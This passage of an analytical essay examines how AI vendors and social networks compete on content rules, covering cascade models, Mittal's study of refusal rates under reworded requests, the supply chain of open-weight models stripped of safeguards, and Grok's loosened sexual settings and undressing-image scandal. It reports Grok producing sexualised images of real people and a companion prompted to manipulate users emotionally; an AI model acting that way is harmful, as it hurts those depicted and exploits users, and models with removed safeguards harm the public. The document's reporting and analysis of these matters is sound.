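Every arrival or departure changes the mix of users, so a few people can cause many others to join or leave. If the first people to join a platform without rules are a few trolls whom everyone dislikes, nobody else will join. Moderation can therefore make a platform larger and more varied, even though it bans people.

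The same cascades can help a newcomer. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, an established platform with sensible rules loses almost everybody. With 1,000 users who all have a threshold of one half, it goes like this:

1. The 100 users at one end of the line each like the posts of 499 of the 999 others. This is just under half, so they would leave if the platform let everyone in.
2. The platform bans the 50 users at the other end. The 100 now stay, and the platform has 950 users.
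3. A newcomer opens with no rules, and the 50 banned users join it.
4. The users closest in taste to the banned 50 like everything on the new platform, whereas on the old one they have to put up with the 100. They move, and the people in the middle follow.
5. Only the 100 remain on the old platform.

This assumes that people judge a platform by the share of its posts they like, not the number. The old platform could have protected itself by banning nobody. It would have lost the 100 but kept the other 900, and a newcomer would have had no banned users to start with. The prospect of a permissive rival can therefore loosen an established platform's rules before the rival exists, because losing 50 users is better than risking the loss of 850.

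In another example, the established platform is almost unconstrained. Of the 1,000 users, 994 post at the same central point and like only each other's posts, while the other six are scattered on either side. The platform can ban all six, or only the three on the left, and nobody in the centre will leave, because the first to move would join a platform full of posts they dislike. An owner with political preferences could use this freedom to narrow the range of opinion that everyone sees.

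The banned users in the first example are close in taste to a large part of the public, but those in the second are isolated, so nobody follows them.

People can also feel driven off a platform whose rules are even-handed. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) studies a platform that removes toxic posts from both sides of a political divide. The remaining civil posts reach more readers, and many of the extra readers of a minority member's posts are opponents.

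To illustrate the effect in their model, suppose 70 percent of users belong to the majority. On the author's own side, 50 percent of readers like a civil post and 25 percent dislike it, while on the other side 20 percent like it and 55 percent dislike it. For every 100 extra readers, a majority author gets 41 likes and 34 dislikes, and a minority author gets 29 likes and 46 dislikes. If authors care about both, more exposure encourages the majority to post and discourages the minority. Personalized feeds protect minority authors from this hostility, but they also show those authors' posts to fewer people and can encourage toxic posts within each group.

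Chatbots remove most of these effects because a customer sees only her own conversation. In Dwork and colleagues' terms, *λ* is 0, so her threshold is also 0, and other people's requests give her no reason to leave. A vendor that refuses 50 customers may lose those 50, but it won't lose another 850 who want to be near them. Likewise, having a crowd of customers in the middle doesn't keep the others from leaving. Unlike a new social network, a new AI vendor can therefore win customers one at a time, but it can't count on a sudden influx.

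### What became of the networks that competed on rules

Five networks have tried to draw people away from Twitter, now X, partly by having different rules. Gab, Parler and Truth Social promised fewer restrictions. Mastodon and Bluesky later attracted people who disliked what Elon Musk was doing with X. Mastodon is made up of independent servers that each set their own rules.

Three of the five have reasonably recent user counts. Political Wire's *Trump’s Truth Social Faces a Sharp Decline in Traffic* (2026) and Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months* report counts from the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb, and Marketful's *43 Mastodon Statistics for 2026* (2026) gives those for Mastodon.

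| Network | Peak | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Social | 420,000 daily users (June 2025) | 260,000 (September 2026) | −38% |
| Bluesky, mobile app | 22.1 million monthly users (late 2024) | 10.7 million (second quarter of 2026) | −52% |
| Mastodon | 2.6 million monthly users (November 2022) | 0.75 to 1 million (April 2026) | −62% to −71% |

These numbers are rough, and Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) warns readers to be very sceptical of outside estimates of app use. The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026) points out that Bluesky's registered accounts have kept growing while its active users fell. Still, the declines are large and have occurred on both strict and permissive networks.

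Gab is still running but tiny, with about 100,000 active users by a 2022 estimate. Gab AI's annual filing, *Form C-AR* (2026), reports revenue of $1.73 million for 2025, down 10 percent from the year before, with five employees and a loss of $73,000. Parler had between 700,000 and a million active users in early 2022. According to Fortune (2023), it went offline in April 2023, when a media company bought it, and new owners announced a relaunch that December. It is online again.

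A sitting president posts on Truth Social every day, yet it has fewer daily users than many newspapers have readers. Early projections gave it 81 million users by 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Its parent company took in $3.7 million in 2025 and lost more than $700 million, though the company has other ventures and not all of the loss came from the network.

Bluesky came closest to the kind of cascade that Dwork and colleagues describe. Its numbers jumped after the November 2024 American election, when many people left X. By early April 2026, however, the number of people posting each day had fallen back to its September 2024 level, according to *Is Bluesky dying?*. A scandal over Grok, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs, brought a smaller number of newcomers, but Bluesky lost that gain within three months.

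Some of those who left X have returned reluctantly. Birchler (2026), in *Why does this chart just go down?*, quotes the technology writer M.G. Siegler on journalists who would rather avoid X but feel their businesses require them to be there. The established platform in Dwork and colleagues' second example keeps its users in a similar way, though the journalists stay for their readers rather than for posts they like.

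Imitation may have hurt the permissive networks too. After Musk relaxed Twitter's rules in 2022, people who wanted looser moderation could find it on a much larger network. This can't be the whole explanation, since Truth Social reached its peak almost three years later. Threads is the only newcomer that has matched X in size, with an estimated 141 million daily users in January 2026 compared with X's 125 million. It belongs to Meta, which could bring users over from Instagram, and it didn't need distinctive rules to grow.

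The experience of these networks applies only partly to AI vendors. The networks struggled mainly because people wanted to be where everyone else was, which mostly isn't a concern with chatbots. AI vendors do face the same threat of imitation, and cheap customization increases it.

Bluesky also tried to split norms within one network. In 2024 it began letting users create moderation filters and share them, so that each person could choose stricter or looser moderation. Everyone still had to accept a baseline. Its chief executive, Jay Graber, told Fortune (2024) that this would roughly match Twitter's standards before Musk. Within two months, outside groups of volunteers were applying most of the labels that the filters rely on, and some used them to tag topics rather than objectionable content. People have still left Bluesky, even though they had plenty of filters to choose from.

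### How far leading models differ

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models from 2024 and 2025 on both stated rules and behaviour. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked each model five questions about when it would refuse, when it would comply and whether a fictional or professional framing would matter. Another model sorted the answers by type of rule. An absolute rule allows no exceptions, a conditional rule names some, and an adaptive rule also depends on framing. Some answers were too vague to classify.

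Mittal then sent the models three sets of requests and recorded how often they refused. The table below leaves out the smallest set, which mixed safe and unsafe requests.

| Model | Most common type of stated rule | Refused, plainly harmful requests | Refused, the same requests reworded | Refused, alarming but mostly harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Adaptive, 71% | 67% | 23% | 48% |
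| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Absolute, 44% | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Absolute, 76% | 66% | 14% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | Absolute, 80% | 56% | 19% | 30% |

All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, or 11 percent. Mittal concludes that safety training doesn't converge on a shared policy. The figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because o4-mini's answers were too vague to classify in 13 categories, which made agreement impossible there, and GPT-4.1 stated an absolute rule in only nine. If each model's rule types had been randomly distributed across the categories, all four would have agreed in two or three.

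The models' stated rules are also a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek stated the same type of rule in only 31 percent of categories, yet refused almost identical shares of the plainly harmful requests. DeepSeek and Llama mostly stated rules with no exceptions, but their behaviour matched those rules only about a quarter of the time. A buyer who compared vendors by asking their models about their values would find differences that may not exist in use and miss some of the differences that do.

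Two products from the same company can differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. Of the reworded requests in Mittal's test set, o4-mini refused 75 percent and GPT-4.1 refused 23 percent, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Llama, which come from three different developers, were within nine points of each other. The gap between the two OpenAI models is probably because o4-mini works through a problem before it answers, rather than because OpenAI wanted to sell two different norms. Either way, a customer choosing between them was also choosing how much the model would refuse.

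There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. The classifier counted very short replies as refusals, and o4-mini's 100 percent refusal rate on mostly harmless requests looks too high for a usable product. The requests may also be less harmless than described, because Mittal reports 1,974 of them but elsewhere gives the size of the harmless benchmark as 1,319. Mittal also calls DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that sorted the rules, external to the comparison, although it is one of the four models compared.

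Vendors' defaults also differ in their political answers and stated values, but much less than their customers do. Models differed enough to complement one another in Collina and colleagues' test on American opinion surveys, but they clustered together in the World Values Survey comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the differences are growing, because Mittal tested each model at one point in time and developers have since replaced all four with stronger ones. The automated audits that Leike described are the closest available evidence of a trend. They suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were converging in late 2025, with xAI as an outlier. But the audits combine refusals with honesty and many other behaviors, so two models could earn the same score and still differ in what they allow in a battle scene. To settle the question, researchers would need to send the same contested requests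 to each vendor's new models every few months, in every mode the vendor offers.

### Who changes the default

A vendor that offers a long menu of settings splits norms only to the extent that people use it. In the entry example, a setting needs 20,000 users to cover the expense of its testing and legal review. For a vendor with a million users, that is 2 percent. If only 1 percent would ever open the menu, no setting would cover that expense, however little the tuning costs.

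The most useful number in this debate is how many users change a setting, which vendors can count but outsiders mostly can't. Bluesky offers a hint from a different kind of choice. Its users can use their own web domain in their account name, which makes them less dependent on the company, yet the vast majority keep the company's standard address. Setting up a domain takes more effort than choosing from a menu, so the Bluesky figure probably understates how many people would pick a different value setting. People whose requests are regularly refused also have a stronger reason to look for a different setting.

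Organizations can change the default for people who would never change the settings themselves. A school district with 20,000 pupils reaches the threshold with a single contract, and an employer or a hospital group can do the same. Settings sold to organizations are therefore likely to multiply faster than settings offered to individuals, and norms will split more by institution than by personal taste. For example, a pupil who moves to another district may find that the same model from the same vendor no longer answers a question it used to answer.

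A vendor could also infer a setting from a user's age, location or past conversations instead of offering a menu. Almost every user would then have a setting that fits them better than the old default, but they wouldn't have chosen it and might not know that other people get different answers.

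## What open-weight models show about supply and demand

Customization is closest to free with open-weight models, because anyone can modify one with a short training run and without permission. Many of the people who do this are hobbyists who probably skip the testing and legal review that make a new setting expensive for a vendor. If cost is what keeps norms from diverging, they should diverge first among open-weight models.

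A modified model usually passes through several hands before anyone uses it. Say a developer releases a model that refuses to write a novelist's battle scene. A modifier makes a version that doesn't refuse and uploads it to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That version is too big to run on the novelist's laptop, so a repackager publishes a compressed copy. Someone adds the copy to the catalogue of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command. A programmer then builds a writing app on top of it, and the app is the only part the novelist sees.

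### Who supplies permissive models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research firm 10a Labs, traced this chain for permissive models, meaning models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. The firm searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything that 15 prolific producers had published, which gave it 17,727 candidates. The language model GPT-5 sorted these and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original permissive models and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 copies per original. A similar search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a permissive model.

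| Stage | Number found | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the base models | Not counted | Four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) are behind roughly 78% of permissive models |
| Modifiers | At least 1,055 | 22 of them made 31% of the originals; 61% published only one |
| Repackagers | At least 1,011 | Three accounts made 52% of the copies |
| Applications | 1,643 | One family of permissive models is behind 30% of them |

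The modifiers are the least concentrated group, but an earlier study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that the top 5 percent of producers had made 60 percent of permissive models. It also found that these models complied with only 74 percent of unsafe requests, so users may still get refusals.

The counts are approximate. GPT-5 classified each candidate once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The search would have missed permissive models with bland names, and it didn't cover private collections or the Chinese hosting sites. It listed the full output of 15 known producers but not of everyone else, which probably makes production look a little more concentrated than it is.

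A different method produced a similar total. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from 1,218 known permissive models and followed the links between models and the models or data they came from. They identified 11,598 permissive models. They tested a random sample of 84 and all were permissive, so it is unlikely that more than about 4 percent of the total were mistakes. But the two totals agree partly by coincidence, because Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards.

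### What automation did to supply

Removing a model's safeguards took some knowledge of how models work inside until late 2025, when a free program automated the job. According to 10a Labs, modifiers published about 89 original permissive models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over those four and a half months, the number of people who had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

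The program can't account for the whole increase. It produced a little over half of the new models, or around 180 a month. Other methods produced about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the program, since a fifth of all the originals carry no information about how they were made. Output may also have been rising before the program appeared, which an average over 22 months would hide.

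Automation also seems to have led more people to keep producing models. Just under half of the program's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used some of the older methods.

Modifiers also switch easily between base models. Chinese developers' models were the base for 1 percent of new permissive releases in early 2024 and 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has stayed near half since. 10a Labs thinks modifiers were using whatever good model was available. If one developer stopped releasing open-weight models, the supply of permissive models would therefore shrink little unless the other large developers stopped too.

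### Why there are many producers and few distributors

Modifying a model can take just a weekend, and most people who do it publish only one. Repackaging involves the same steps for every model, so people who do it often benefit from automating it. Suppose that compressing and uploading a model takes two hours by hand, while an automated system takes 100 hours to build and then three minutes per model. The system is worth building only for someone who expects to publish more than about 50 copies. The busiest repackager in the 10a Labs data has published 2,905 permissive copies. With these invented figures, that would take 5,810 hours by hand but about 245 with the system, including the time to build it.

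Reputation probably adds to the advantage. A user who has downloaded a working copy from one account has good reason to return to it, because a badly compressed model may give worse answers without an obvious sign of a fault. The busiest account also takes requests, and its page has about 3,000 public discussions. Repackagers therefore tend to copy what people ask for. Others made about 1,800 copies of one popular modifier's 192 models, more than nine per model, compared with an average of about two for everyone else's models.

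Ordinary open-weight models have a similar layer of intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that three organizations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. The trade in permissive models partly depends on this kind of general repackaging. The third-largest repackager of permissive models is a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which appeared in the 10a Labs count.

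A repackager with a third of the supply can't raise its prices the way a firm with that share could in most markets, because the copies are free and a thousand other people know how to make them. 10a Labs argues that because there are few large repackagers, acting against them would reduce availability more than acting against modifiers. This is probably right in the short run, but the effect won't last if a new repackager can build an equivalent system in a few weeks.

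A partial test came when the second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They report that copies of its models still circulate. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that a third of the permissive models in their study were also on five other hosting sites. Knowing whether other repackagers have taken over the missing account's share of new releases would settle the matter, but the data end too early to show that.

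### Why applications followed ease of installation

Growth in new applications accelerated in mid-2025, before the automated program arrived in November, which suggests that it did not depend on the supply of models. 10a Labs counted about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. It attributes the growth to Ollama, which was maturing as a way to distribute models at the time. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43 percent of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14 percent.

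A programmer building an application needs one model that works. By October 2025 there were already nearly 2,000 original models with permissive licences. The next 1,500 gave programmers more choice but didn't make any model easier to install, whereas a catalogue that reduces installation to one command saves time for every programmer who uses it.

The most widely used family of permissive models, which powers 499 of the applications, seems to be popular mainly because it is available by default in Ollama's catalogue. Most people apparently take the permissive model that is easiest to get, just as most users of an ordinary chatbot probably keep the default settings.

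The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth, though. AI coding tools also improved during 2025, which made every kind of application easier to write. A comparison with ordinary applications built on open-weight models would help separate the two explanations, but 10a Labs didn't make one.

Ollama's investors are betting that distribution is valuable. The company raised $65 million in July 2026, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform*. In *8.9 Million AI Users* (2026), Tomasz Tunguz, whose firm led the investment, says Ollama reaches 8.9 million developers and gains a million new installations a week. Most of that use presumably involves ordinary models, and the people who modify models mostly give their versions away.

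### What the applications do

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. That figure may overstate the share that is harmful. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, which might include a tool that a company uses to test its own network. It also covers content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might include an app for violent fiction. 10a Labs classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous and reports no category for harmless applications. The true number of malicious applications could also be higher, because criminals have good reason to keep their code off a public website.

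General chatbots made up 37 percent of the total, and security tools and document-processing tools each made up 16 percent. Another 92 applications offered erotic role-play or stories.

Many of these projects probably have few users. GitHub users mark projects they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. The erotic ones averaged fewer than four. The number of applications is therefore a better measure of how many people are experimenting with permissive models than of how many depend on them.

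### How much of the ecosystem is permissive

The 11,635 permissive originals and copies amount to less than 0.6 percent of the more than two million models Hugging Face hosted when Longpre and colleagues wrote. But that total includes image generators, speech recognisers and many abandoned experiments. Text generators accounted for about a fifth of downloads in 2025. If they were also a fifth of the models, the permissive originals and copies would make up about 3 percent of text generators.

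Permissive models' share of use matters more than their share of files, but it is harder to determine. Lin and colleagues found 25 permissive models with more than a million downloads each. The most downloaded, with 19 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model released without safeguards, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many people were looking for a model that refuses nothing.

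Downloads and fine-tuning, which means training a model further, are both heavily concentrated in a small share of models. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 percent of downloads, and 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80 percent of the fine-tuned versions.

The first figure probably overstates how concentrated downloads are. Bhandari and colleagues used Hugging Face's published totals, which include automated downloads that don't reflect real use. One popular program, for example, fetches the same small, outdated model whenever its automatic tests run. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. Even so, just under half of downloads went to 2,875 of the 851,000 models they analyzed, or about a third of one percent. These were all the models that had ranked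 among the 200 most downloaded in any week over five years.

The leading developers of open-weight models change over time. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads before late 2022 and only a small share by 2025. Longpre and colleagues link much of this shift to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022. Thousands of people trained adapters for it, many for particular artistic styles, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained share.

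The image adapters are the best evidence that cheap customization can produce real variety, because users wanted thousands of different styles, and people who modify models supplied them. The makers of permissive text models, by contrast, mostly make the same change to different base models, so their thousands of releases reflect a few norms. Text models with more varied values may exist, but 10a Labs searched only for missing safeguards, so its data would not include a model trained to follow a religious school's rules or to be stricter than the original.

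### Firms that sell permissiveness

Although permissive models are free, several companies make money from them or are trying to. The best documented is Venice.ai, founded in 2024 by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees and Jesse Proudman. It offers more than 200 models through one website and programming interface. It filters less than its competitors and promises not to store conversations on its servers. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that over 3.5 million users have signed up and that the service handles about 1.3 trillion tokens a month. The company became profitable in early 2026. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reports that its annual revenue is running at more than $70 million.

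Venice earns about $20 per registered user a year, compared with about $4 for Gab and Truth Social. At $20, a setting that cost $200,000 to test and review would need 10,000 users to pay for itself in a year. The comparison with the social networks is loose, because they rely on advertising and many of Venice's registered users may be inactive.

Venice's prices suggest that most of its revenue doesn't come from permissive text. 10a Labs reports that its main permissive model costs $0.20 per million input tokens and its role-play model $0.50. If Venice sold all 1.3 trillion monthly tokens at the higher price, it would take in $7.8 million a year, about a ninth of its reported revenue. Vendors usually charge more for output tokens, but probably not enough to close the gap. Subscriptions, more expensive models and other services must supply much of the rest. Some customers may have come mainly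 for privacy, and some use Venice to reach ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic anonymously, so outsiders can't tell how much of the revenue depends on looser limits.

Venice is also not the only source of its permissive model. It commissioned the model from the creator of the model family that dominates the applications, and reported that the model refused only 2.2 percent of requests. Community repackagers have since published 73 free copies, so any customer with suitable hardware can run it without Venice. This limits what the company can charge for permissiveness alone.

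Smaller services sell to narrower groups. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on permissive models. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If 14,000 people paid that price, Muah.AI would earn about $3.4 million a year.

Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and sells mainly to programmers and security specialists. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company launched its latest model on 31 August 2026, using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month.

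Abliteration, which sells access to uncensored AI models, relies on complaints about refusals in its pitch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about computer security and biology. Abliteration's co-founder, identified only as Devon, says defenders need to reproduce attackers' behaviour to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models*. Anthropic has since offered vetted security professionals looser access, which may win back the customers with the best reasons for leaving. Customers who can't pass the checks, or don't want to be monitored, still have a reason to buy from Abliteration.

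Free permissive versions of GLM-5.3 were already available when Abliteration launched its own. Fame Systems, a German IT site, concludes that the company mainly sells hosting, along with business features such as activity logs and rules that customers can set. The company's page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* listed a $10 monthly plan with about two million tokens, or roughly $5 per million. That plan was for an earlier model, and the service differs from Venice's. Still, the per-token price is 25 times what Venice charges for input to its main permissive model, so a customer who only wanted fewer refusals could get them for much less.

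Even these firms keep some limits. Abliteration told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Venice has some safeguards against illegal activity and lets users choose between models with different levels of moderation. Multiverse Computing, which released modified versions of two Chinese models in July 2026, removed far fewer restrictions. Its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) promises full answers on censored topics, for uses such as journalism and research, but says the models still refuse harmful requests. In product names, "uncensored" can therefore mean anything from answering political questions to writing attack code.

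A company with investors and a bank account has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous uploader does, which may be why the sellers keep any limits. Those limits are narrow, though, and checks on customers are weak. SC Media reports that Abliteration has no robust identity verification yet. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety specialist, compares models like Abliteration's to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that he was alarmed to see American companies selling dangerous capabilities without regulation.

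The application data suggest that use depends more on convenience than on whether a model exists, and the largest models are very inconvenient to run at home. Half of the models people download from Hugging Face have fewer than about 400 million parameters, and 41 percent of the permissive models that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion, small enough to run on a good laptop. A hosted service lets someone with no special hardware use a far more capable model for a few dollars, so it may add more to both good and bad uses of permissive models than another thousand free uploads would. That would weaken Abliteration's best defence, which is that anyone could already download an equivalent model for free.

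## Whether permissive products win customers

Venice and Abliteration sell to people who seek out a permissive model. In 2025, xAI offered permissive settings to the general public by allowing the sexual content that most chatbots refuse by default. Its chatbot, Grok, gained users quickly and then lost many of them. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that October and shelved it five months later without launching it.

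### How Grok loosened its settings

xAI entered the market in 2023, years behind its main rivals, and for a long time Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, describe how Elon Musk tried to change this after he left his government post in May 2025. In meeting after meeting he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

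xAI changed both Grok's training and its instructions. The company had told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that rule, and one team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. xAI also released Ani, an anime-style companion with written instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Other companions had instructions to hold people's attention by appealing to their emotions.

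xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. At X, Musk's social network, safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone.

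In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The people in these photographs had no part in the transaction between xAI and the users who made the images.

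During the scandal, xAI limited image generation to paying accounts, which critics described as charging for the abuse. X then said it would stop people from creating images of real people in revealing clothing where this is illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. xAI began recruiting more safety staff.

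### What happened to Grok's audience

Grok kept attracting new users during the scandal. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 12.0 percent in December to 15.2 percent in January. Its daily downloads rose from around 500,000 to nearly a million just as the story broke.

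Most of Grok's growth came before the scandal, though. Its share was 1.6 percent in January 2025 and rose 10.4 points over the next eleven months, then 3.2 points during the scandal. The companions and looser sexual content arrived partway through those eleven months and may explain some of that growth. But Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini gained almost as much over the same year, rising from 14.7 to 25.2 percent, without a comparable reputation for loose rules.

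The January gain didn't last, according to download estimates from the firm AppMagic, reported by Social Media Today, and counts of app users and web visits in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead*. The main contrary figure comes from the share prospectus of SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, and is reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

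| Measure | Source | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US chatbot-app users | Kantrowitz | 12.0% (December 2025) | 15.2% (January 2026) | +3.2 points |
| Monthly users of Grok features | EconoTimes | 89 million (end of 2025) | 117 million (March 2026) | +31% |
| App downloads per month | Social Media Today | Over 20 million (January 2026) | 8.3 million (April 2026) | About −60% |
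| Daily app users worldwide | Aaj News | 13.9 million (March 2026) | 12.2 million (April 2026) | −12.5% |
| Daily web visits worldwide | Aaj News | 10.5 million (March 2026) | 9.3 million (April 2026) | −11% |

SpaceX's count probably includes people who use Grok inside X, and it ends in March, so it doesn't contradict the later declines. Downloads averaged about 277,000 a day in April, well below the 500,000 a day in late December, before most people had heard of the scandal. However, the two figures come from different firms.

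The monthly figures are consistent with two explanations for this decline. Social Media Today links it to the restrictions, which took free image generation away from people who had come for it. If so, Grok lost users because it became stricter, which supports the view that permissive settings attract customers. Alternatively, people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity and soon lost interest, in which case the permissive features never did much to keep them.

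Sexual use remained common. Gruber (2026) quotes a June report in The Information in which two recent xAI employees estimated that pornography, adult role-play and similar uses accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Herald Business adds that many people sent such requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper.

The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from two former employees, and it measures the share of traffic rather than the share of users. If one user in ten came for sexual content and each of them made twelve times as many requests as each of the others, they would produce 57 percent of the traffic. Sexual content could therefore account for most of a vendor's traffic even if most of its customers came for something else.

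Most of this material probably never appeared in public. Herald Business, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that xAI's models made 10 billion images a month in early 2026. At that rate, the 3 million images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted over eleven days would be less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 3.7 billion made in that time. If the employees are right, the undressing scandal involved a small part of Grok's sexual output, and much of the rest may have been fantasy that harmed nobody outside the conversation. xAI could perhaps have banned edits of real people's photographs and kept most of that audience.

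Grok's American audience kept shrinking until August 2026. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that daily users rose by 1.9 percent that month, the first increase since February, after xAI released Grok 4.6. xAI had promoted that model for long-running agents and interactive work, so a more capable product ended the decline, rather than a more permissive one.

The same data show that the most active tenth of Grok's users still spend more time in the app than the most active tenth of ChatGPT's or Claude's, though their time has fallen for three months in a row. Apptopia had noticed in July that Grok users were increasingly trying other chatbots. This fits the idea that people can keep one assistant for most tasks and another for requests the first one refuses.

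Claude grew faster than Grok had. Its share of daily US app users rose 15.3 points in seven months, from 1.3 percent in December to 16.6 percent in July, while Grok's had risen 13.6 points in twelve. Claude's share then slipped to 14.4 percent in August. Anthropic sells no equivalent of Ani, and many customers complain that its models refuse too much. Publicity may have helped Claude too, since its downloads peaked in March, shortly after President Trump's public break with the company.

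### Business customers and revenue

The gap is wider among businesses. SaaStr reports that Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 people on which models their organisations use and plan to keep using. SaaStr calls Grok "a rounding error". Claude rose from 21 to 48 percent in the year to March 2026 and Gemini from 27 to 40 percent, while OpenAI fell from 62 percent in September 2025 to 56 percent.

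Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers* summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which former employees said that xAI had intended sexual content to increase engagement, but the strategy "never panned out". A research firm's chief strategist told the Journal that Grok had barely grown among businesses.

The firm that ran the survey credits much of Claude's growth to coding assistants, so businesses may not have been rewarding Claude for its caution or punishing Grok for its scandal. A company that wanted software written may have passed over Grok because it wrote worse code, and might have done so even if Ani had never existed.

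Grok's reputation may still have hurt it indirectly. In Morning Consult's survey *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not*, the chatbot's strongest association was chatting out of boredom, and its score for researching topics fell from +2.1 to −1.4 between two rounds. A product people see as entertainment is harder to sell to an accounting department. But Morning Consult gives Grok's link to X and its casual tone as likely reasons, so sexual content may have contributed little.

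More recently, businesses have started to buy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reports that Grok Bot, an agent that browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices, launched in August 2026 and had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, twice as many as in September. SpaceX says businesses are the fastest-growing group. This is only two months of growth, but it suggests that many buyers will overlook a vendor's past if the product is useful.

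These users may not be profitable. Musk wrote on X that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX's AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, but much of the growth came from renting data centres to Anthropic and Google. If each of the 800,000 Grok Bot users paid $30 a month (an assumed price), they would bring in $72 million a quarter, or about 1 percent of the division's revenue. The division's revenue is therefore almost no evidence of whether customers like Grok's rules.

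Musk's complaint also shows a problem with measuring success in user active seconds. On an ad-funded social network, another hour of use means more ads. When a chatbot subscriber pays a flat fee, another hour brings in no extra revenue but uses more computing power. In a hypothetical case where subscribers pay $20 a month, the vendor earns $15 on one who costs $5 to serve and loses $10 on a devoted one who costs $30. A jealous companion that keeps people talking all evening may therefore attract the least profitable customers, unless the vendor limits their use or charges them for it.

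### Why OpenAI shelved its adult mode

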